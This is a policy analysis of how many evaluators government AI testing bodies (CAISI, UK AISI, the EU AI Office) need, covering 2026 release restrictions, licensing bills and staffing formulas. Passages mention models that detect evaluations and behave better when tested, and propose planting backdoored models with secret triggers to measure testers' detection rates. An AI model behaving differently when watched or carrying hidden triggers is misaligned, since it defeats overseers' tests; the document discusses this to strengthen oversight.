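Government testing has led companies to fix safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, that could have let an attacker take control of the session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but customers were already using the product. OpenAI did not report postponing a release because of these findings.

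### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on its own. IFP writes that the government was largely unprepared, despite more than a year of warnings that such a model was coming. The White House hurriedly set up a task force from several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Only some agencies could use the model. CISA, which helps defend power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release.

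A better-staffed testing center could have tracked the cyber skills of each new model and briefed other agencies before April. IFP writes that such briefings are infrequent because the government has too few experts to give them. IFP also wants the center to help set up a network through which banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks and receive warnings.

IFP thinks a center with about the $27 million the administration has requested could test new models for cyber and weapons risks but could do little for that network. The requested increase might therefore have produced an earlier warning without making it much easier to get that warning to the banks.

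IFP is arguing for a larger budget, and no one can test whether a bigger center would have changed what happened in April 2026. More testers would not have given CISA access to Mythos, because that access depended on Anthropic and on decisions elsewhere in the government.

The White House told Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Mowshowitz wrote that requiring permission for powerful models could be right if the government did it well, but that the administration had avoided preparing to do it in an orderly and informed way.

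### Models the government held back

On June 12, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary access, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards.

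Anthropic then added a filter that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The company restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model had been offline for almost three weeks.

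CAISI's tests may have helped end the ban, but earlier tests had not prevented it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and they had assured it the model was safe. Cato adds that the government offered verbal evidence for the ban but no report of an expert evaluation. Extra testers would have made a difference only if officials had consulted them before acting.

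OpenAI's case is closer to a delay caused by limited evaluation capacity. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration built a framework for testing new models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. It instead began with about 20 companies (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

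Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

If the government had already had a working test procedure, it might have finished testing before June 26. But hiring testers would not have settled who was in charge. Developers were unsure because the White House had made the request to OpenAI while the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic (Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, 2026).

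The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The Cato Institute, which usually disagrees with that left-leaning think tank, also calls the result a disguised licensing system. The White House calls its unpublished framework voluntary. Developers may still wait for the government's informal approval if they now expect trouble for releasing a model without it. A shortage of testers could then delay releases even though no law requires approval.

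In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters report, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). UK AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, but it cannot test a model that the developer withholds. A slow American review would also leave UK AISI less time to test a model before its release, unless the company postponed the release.

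### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

The powers are meant to escalate, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

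1. The office demands documents, such as test results and summaries of training data.
2. If these are not enough, or if its panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, it evaluates the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for the source code.
3. If it finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require changes or take the model off the market.

The office can hold a formal dialogue with the company before evaluating a model or ordering changes. If the company promises to fix a problem, the European Commission can make the promise binding.

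The office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Christoph suggested starting more assertively, by sending information requests to every company that had signed the office's voluntary code of practice. A small number of formal requests in the first months could therefore be due to the office's preference for dialogue as easily as to a shortage of staff.

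In May 2026, before the office's new powers began, Christoph predicted that staffing would be a problem. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to help it. When the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against large platforms in 2023, it had more people, with years of experience in competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

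The size of the EU AI Office's staff has little effect on when developers release models, because they do not have to wait for the office to evaluate a model first. If a model is faulty, a slow evaluation means that Europeans use it for longer before anyone orders a change.

### If approval became compulsory

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three ways to give the government more control over the release of AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing of advanced models.

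| Proposal | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government must approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organizations | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

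Suppose Congress instead made CAISI approve every major model with its present staff. The center had done 40 evaluations by May 2026, and its predecessor signed its first testing agreements with developers in August 2024, so the rate is about two a month, or 24 a year. With that rate, the queue formula used for drugs and reactors gives a rough estimate of the wait. The table counts only the six companies that signed the September accord.

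| Major releases per company each year | Total | Average wait at 24 reviews a year | Average wait at 12 reviews a year | Reviews a year needed for a one-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 20 days | 2 months | 18 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 month | Queue keeps growing | 24 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 months | Queue keeps growing | 30 |
| 4 | 24 | Queue keeps growing | Queue keeps growing | 36 |

A leading company could plausibly release three or four models a year, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the spring and GPT-5.6 in June. The average model would wait two months at three releases a year, and the center would never catch up at four.

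The column for 12 reviews may be more realistic. It is based on an approval taking twice as much work as the average past evaluation, because officials would have to justify a refusal and perhaps defend it in court. Two releases per company would then be too many to review.

The result also depends on what counts as a release. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, which a regulator could treat as one model or three. The SAFE AI Act would add to the workload by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. In practice the center could shorten some of these waits by reviewing several models at once and giving the most dangerous ones priority. But companies often release models soon after a rival does, and applications that arrive close together make the queue longer.

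Under the MONITOR Act, independent organizations would do most of the testing, so the government would need fewer testers of its own, mainly to check the organizations' reports.

Congress could also limit delays by letting a company release its model if the government had not objected within, say, 30 days. A shortage of staff would then weaken the reviews instead of delaying the models, as under America's 1938 drug law.

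### Arguments about delay

OpenAI agreed to the limited release of GPT-5.6 but does not want the practice to become permanent. The company argues that limited release keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people defending computer systems against attack (OpenAI). Delay also takes up a larger share of an AI model's time on the market than of a drug's. A new drug can sell for years after a ten-month review, while a two-month wait could take up much of the time before a better AI model appears.

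The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval of AI models because it expects that companies would capture the regulator and that politicians would punish companies they dislike. But it considers the current improvised system worse in some ways, since a formal process would have to give public reasons, rely on technical evidence and allow appeals.

A government could limit delays by building up the testing body before giving it the power to hold up releases. The SAFE AI Act would partly do this, because most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18 months the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The wait would be useful if the government spent it hiring and training testers, but a normal federal budget takes about two years from the first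 proposal to the final spending plan, so Congress would have to provide the money sooner. That may be politically difficult, because AI developers who never have to wait for a test have little reason to lobby for more testers.

Public testing could also speed up the use of AI. Most banks, hospitals and government offices cannot examine a frontier model themselves, and some may put off buying one until somebody they trust has done so. IFP wants the center's tests to help federal agencies decide which systems they can use and with what safeguards. Anthropic mentioned CAISI's assessment when it brought back Fable 5, presumably to reassure customers.

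There is little evidence yet on how much public tests affect buyers. Any effect will be small as long as the center publishes no reports, because customers must rely on the developer's account of what the testers found.

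## How many evaluators frontier AI models would need

A public body that tested every major frontier model would probably need about 40 to 200 people. The lower figure comes from a simple workload calculation and the higher one from the more ambitious published estimates. Britain's institute and the EU's enforcement units are within that range, but the American center is probably below it. None of the estimates is based on evidence of how many dangers a given number of testers would find.

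### Present staff

A testing body's headcount can overstate its number of evaluators because it also includes lawyers, policy advisers and managers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff.

The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them when enforcement began in August 2026. The Commission expected about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.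 McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion of 38 people at about the same time. These are probably the same posts, so adding the figures would count them twice.

NIST's FY2027 budget request gives staff numbers only for the agency's AI work as a whole, which had 93 posts in FY2026, equal to 82 full-time workers. The American center's staff therefore has to be estimated from its $11 million budget. That would pay for about 16 people at the NIST AI program's average of about $683,000 per full-time worker, which includes grants and contracts, or about 31 at $350,000, IFP's figure for the full cost of a technical employee.

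| Body | All staff | Staff closest to testing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | about 250 (August 2025) | more than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | more than 140 | more than 40 in the safety unit |
| CAISI | perhaps 16 to 31 | unknown |
| METR | 30 | unknown |

METR's staff count comes from *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The paper argues that if METR needs 30 people to study mainly the risks of models that act on their own, the EU AI Office is unlikely to cover every such risk with its present staff. But METR invents many of its methods, which takes more people than applying them. A regulator using METR's published methods could cover the same subject with fewer than 30 people.

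### What the published estimates assume

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It listed the tasks that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated the staff needed for each, and priced two versions of the center. The smaller would cost $26 million a year and run basic tests for the main dangers. The larger would cost $84 million and carry out all the tasks.

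IFP starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs. It adds 10 percent for further overhead. It then adds 10 percent of the new total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Working backwards from the two budgets gives the approximate number of staff:

- Smaller center = $26 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 = 57 people
- Larger center = $84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 = 185 people

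Not all of the 185 people would test models. IFP allots $24.6 million to developing tests and standards and $13.7 million to running tests and following AI progress. If those sums cover only staff, they would pay for about 110 people, close to UK AISI's current technical staff. This similarity only weakly supports IFP's estimate, because IFP based it partly on UK AISI's staffing. IFP also consulted people at leading evaluation organizations, who know the work well but may favor larger budgets for it.

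IFP applies one salary to everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The total of about $455,000 per person still looks reasonable compared with $472,000 for each new post in NIST's request and about $350,000 for each UK AISI employee.

#### NIST's 34 posts

NIST asked for 34 new posts for the center in FY2027. It expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time workers in the first year. The posts include five AI evaluation scientists, five AI research scientists, two physical scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. None has "biologist" or "chemist" in the title, although the center is supposed to test for chemical and biological threats. The physical scientists might cover some of that work, or the center could rely on other agencies.

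Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16.1 million increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications. NIST also forecast how many testing reports the center would publish:

| Year | With the increase | Without it | Extra reports | Cost per extra report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 | 4 | $4.0 million |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 | 6 | $2.7 million |
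| 2029 | 12 | 5 | 7 | $2.3 million |

The last column assumes Congress provides the same increase every year. Counting only the $11 million meant for rapid testing would lower the 2029 cost to $1.6 million per extra report.

Neither figure is the price of testing a model, because the measure counts only published reports. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, far more than the number of reports it planned to publish, so the measure misses much of its work. The center could also raise the count by splitting one long report into three short ones. A confidential test that leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault may be worth more than a published report that finds nothing.

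#### Proposals for the EU

The methods behind the estimates for Europe are less clear. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI proposed 100 staff for the safety unit and 200 for carrying out the AI Act as a whole. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph reported that figure without explaining how Pour Demain had reached it.

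If the Commission fills the new posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people. That would be about two thirds of Pour Demain's figure, three years before its deadline. It is harder to compare the total with the drafters' 200, because other units and national authorities also carry out the AI Act. Germany alone has proposed 100 full-time staff for its national body, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

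### A staffing formula

A workload calculation makes the assumptions easier to see:

- Testers needed = (models per year × risk areas × person-weeks per test) ÷ (44 × share of time spent testing)

A person works 44 weeks a year after holidays, leave and training. Suppose a body tests 30 models a year in five risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and the strength of safeguards. Each test takes six person-weeks, for example two people working for three weeks. Testers spend half their time on these tests and the rest developing new ones, doing research and briefing officials.

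- Testers needed = (30 × 5 × 6) ÷ (44 × ½) = 900 ÷ 22 = 41

Thirty models is somewhat more than CAISI's past rate of about 24 evaluations a year. The six person-weeks is a guess, and it matters a great deal:

| Assumptions | Testers needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 41 |
| Each test takes 12 person-weeks | 82 |
| A quarter of time spent testing | 82 |
| Full tests for 10 models, one-week checks per risk area for the other 20 | 18 |
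| 15 models, 4 risk areas, 3 person-weeks, three quarters of time | 5 |
| 40 models, 8 risk areas, 12 person-weeks, one third of time | 262 |

A body could therefore justify almost any staff size between 5 and 262 without putting an absurd number into the formula. The formula is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for setting a staff size. For example, someone who wants 20 testers and someone who wants 80 may agree about the dangers but disagree about whether a minor update needs a full test.

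The result also leaves out support staff. If technical workers made up the same share of staff as they did at UK AISI in 2025, a body with 41 testers would have about 114 employees.

NIST's plan suggests six person-weeks is too low. The request implies almost five new posts for each extra report in 2029, while the formula gives 1.4 testers per model. At NIST's rate, 30 models would need about 146 people. The new staff would do other work too, so 146 is probably too high for testing alone.

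#### When models arrive together

A yearly average hides the worst weeks. Suppose three companies submit models at the same time and want to release them in three weeks.

- Work = 3 models × 5 risk areas × 6 person-weeks = 90 person-weeks
- Testers needed = 90 ÷ 3 weeks = 30, if they do nothing else

A staff of 41 could do this testing if it stopped its other work. If testers could still give only half their time to it, the body would need 60. If each test took twice as much work, it would need 60 people testing full time or 120 testing half time.

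Specialization makes the problem worse. If 41 testers were divided evenly among the risk areas, each area would have about eight. If each test took 12 person-weeks, the biology team would need about four and a half weeks to complete the 36 person-weeks of work on the three models. Cyber specialists who finished early could do little to help. The June 2026 order invites developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release, so the biology team would finish slightly too late even if every developer allowed the full period.

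### What raises the need

#### Longer tasks

Testers often judge a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

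Timing people on such tasks takes a lot of labor. If three people each tried 50 tasks of 27 hours, they would work 4,050 hours, or about 2.3 working years. If task length grew at METR's rate, it would increase tenfold in a year, and the same exercise would take 23 working years. Testers can avoid some of this work by estimating task lengths, but the estimates will be less reliable.

This trend also casts doubt on IFP's assumption that many tests will last for years once the center has built them, so that engineers can move on to other work. That may be true of a test for a particular kind of hidden access built into a model. But a test of how well models carry out cyberattacks becomes much less informative once every new model passes it.

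#### Models that recognize tests

A test can make a model look safer than it is if the model recognizes the test and behaves better as a result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. Testers can build more realistic settings and study how the model reasons, but both take time. Hiring more testers may not help if no available method shows how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

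#### Computing

Models often perform better when testers let them work longer or make more attempts. UK AISI found this for cyber tasks in research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite. A test with too small a computing budget can therefore miss a danger that an attacker with a larger budget would find.

IFP's larger center would have about $5.7 million a year for computing. If it tested 30 models in five risk areas, with 100 tasks in each area and 10 attempts at each task, the models would make 150,000 attempts and the center could spend about $38 on each. That is plenty for a short question but may not be enough for an agent that works for many hours. Developers could help by giving testers free use of their models, as some already do for METR.

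The British institute says it has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the EU AI Office would get the computing it needs. They add that renting from commercial cloud companies could be risky when tests use sensitive data or give examiners unusually deep access to a model.

#### Trials with people

Some evaluations need human volunteers, because a model that answers biology questions well may still not help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

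Such a trial is too slow and expensive to repeat for every release. Even if each of the 153 volunteers took part for only one week, the trial would take 153 person-weeks, five times what the formula allows for a whole model. Newer models had also appeared by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. A testing body might run one trial a year to check whether its quicker tests predict what people can do.

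#### Work after release

The formula covers one round of tests per model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that one round is a poor fit for AI agents, because their risks depend on the tools and permissions that customers later give them. An agent that is harmless when it drafts emails may be dangerous once it can move money. The EU AI Office now also supervises AI products made by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms.

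### What lowers the need

Automation can take over much of the routine work. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations, so other bodies don't have to build their own. AI models can also read long test records and flag the parts a person should check. If automation halved the person-weeks per test, the formula would give 20 testers instead of 41. But bodies may use the time saved to run more tests. A model that reads the records can also overlook the same things as the model that produced them.

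Governments could also share results. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that is developing common methods. If Britain tested a model for cyber risks and the United States tested it for biological ones, each would save work. But politics can easily interrupt such an arrangement, as when the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until an American review.

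Within one country, other agencies can supply expertise. IFP expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help develop tests for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, so it gives the center fewer specialists in those subjects. Other agencies could also lend staff or pay the center for evaluations, but IFP thinks these measures would not be enough to support even the smaller version.

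Private evaluators reduce the number of testers governments need more than they reduce the total number needed. If METR tests a model for loss of control, a government can check METR's work instead of repeating it. But many public bodies and private evaluators recruit from the same small group of specialists, so hiring by one can leave another short of staff.

### Pay and hiring

Public testing bodies pay much less than the companies whose models they examine. Most of these figures come from Gardhouse and colleagues, who converted them to dollars. The CAISI figures are the salaries given in NIST's request for scientists and engineers.

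| Employer | Base pay for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| CAISI, requested posts | $143,913 to $169,279 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

EU staff pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in the table. The company figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

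The salaries in the American request are all below the $195,200 that IFP considered necessary to attract and keep technical staff. Raising 34 salaries by $50,000 each would cost $1.7 million a year before benefits, about 6 percent of the center's requested budget. Civil service pay rules may therefore be a bigger obstacle than cost, although IFP notes that NIST has special authority to pay some senior researchers more.

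Recruiting evaluators depends on hiring rules as well as pay. UK AISI pays less than METR, yet it hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can employ people of almost any nationality in many technical roles, and its founders set it up to avoid much of the usual civil service procedure. The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities.

The EU AI Office takes several months to hire staff. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff moved to UK AISI in 2025. Applications to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in September 2025. By summer 2026, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as chief scientific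 adviser.

The office also missed its hiring target. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160, but in 2026 the Commission put the total at just over 140. Funding 40 more posts in 2027 may therefore not add 40 examiners that year.

### Rules that start from a total

Several proposals set the number of evaluators from a budget or a comparison with another organization instead of counting tasks. Such rules are easy to explain to a legislature, but they have little connection to the work evaluators would do.

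#### Matching Britain's share of spending

IFP claims that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its center if it matched the share of government spending that Britain gives UK AISI. The sum would be much smaller, based on British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending of roughly $7 trillion.

- Britain's share = £66 million ÷ £1.3 trillion = 0.0051%
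- American equivalent = 0.0051% × $7 trillion = about $355 million

The British total includes local government, so a fairer comparison would add American state and local spending, which would bring the American total to roughly $10 trillion and the equivalent to about $510 million. Scaling by federal spending alone gives $850 million only if British public spending is about £540 billion. That is close to what British departments spend on day-to-day services, so IFP may have left out pensions, benefits and debt interest for Britain but included them for the United States.

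Even $355 million is 13 times the center's requested budget, but the center may not need that much. Both countries want to test largely the same models, and a larger country does not need more people to test each one. If $84 million is enough to do the work, $355 million would be excessive however large the American economy is.

#### One third for safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. At that minimum, the ratio of other spending to spending on safety and ethical use would be 2:1.

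If the rule were applied to the $1.2 billion that the administration requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, it would set aside $400 million, nearly 15 times the center's request. That would pay for about 880 people at IFP's total cost per person.

Making all 880 examiners would go against the proposal, because Bengio and colleagues wanted the money to fund both evaluation and research on problems such as making AI systems honest and understanding how they work. Some of that research would help examiners, because they can't test for a danger until someone knows how to measure it.

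The rule also makes safety funding depend on promotion funding. When House appropriators refused the $1.2 billion, a strict one-third rule would have removed the $400 million as well, even though companies would have released just as many models. The rule is most useful for keeping funders from neglecting safety, because anyone can check whether they have met it.

#### Copying other regulators

Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's compliance and safety units should have at least 200 staff. The Commission promised to expand its Digital Services Act team to 200, according to an article in European Business Review. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged the largest platforms €58.2 million to cover that law's enforcement in 2025, so a similar AI team might cost about as much.

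The comparison shows that the Commission can build a team of that size for a new technology law, but testing AI models may require a larger or smaller one. Checking how a platform handles illegal posts, for example, takes different skills and a different amount of work from testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons.

Staffing ratios at two older regulators don't reflect the work of testing an AI model before release. The FDA's drug center has about 46 staff for each new drug application it expects in a year, and the NRC has about 14.5 staff working on operating reactors for each reactor. For 30 AI models, those ratios would mean about 1,370 and 435 people. But much of the FDA center's staff works on drugs already on sale, and the NRC's staff oversee reactors that run for decades.

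The FDA's yearly workload forecast is a more useful example than its ratio. An AI testing body could make a similar forecast if it recorded how many hours each evaluation took. If it published those hours, the formula could use a measured figure instead of the six person-weeks.

### What "adequate" would have to mean

To judge whether it had enough evaluators, the government would have to decide which models to test, for which dangers, how quickly, and how likely the tests should be to find a danger that exists. The published estimates include some information about the models and dangers, but almost none about the likelihood of detection.

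That omission can change the answer more than any salary. Suppose two testers working for three weeks have a 60 percent chance of finding a serious fault. If pairs of testers work separately and their chances of success are independent, then:

- One pair finds the fault 60% of the time
- Two pairs find it 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time
- Three pairs find it 1 − 0.4³ = 94% of the time

A government that wanted at least a 90 percent chance of finding a fault would need three pairs of testers. The work per test would rise from six person-weeks to 18, and the formula would give 123 testers instead of 41. If all the pairs used the same methods, they would tend to miss the same faults, and the extra 82 people would help much less. Better methods or deeper access to the model might then be worth more than a larger staff.

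No published estimate has been tested in this way. IFP based its estimate on a comparison of its center with similar bodies, and NIST based its estimate on a forecast of the number of reports. Past testing doesn't show how many evaluators are needed either. UK AISI and CAISI have found flaws that OpenAI then fixed, but those findings don't show how many flaws the testers missed.

A testing body could measure how often it misses faults by planting some. A separate team would train some models to hide a dangerous skill or to misbehave when given a secret phrase, then mix them with ordinary models. Testers would examine them all without knowing which were which. The body could vary the number of testers, their time and their level of access to learn how much each improved the chance of detection. The results would be only a rough guide to how many dangers a given number of staff would find,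 because planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.
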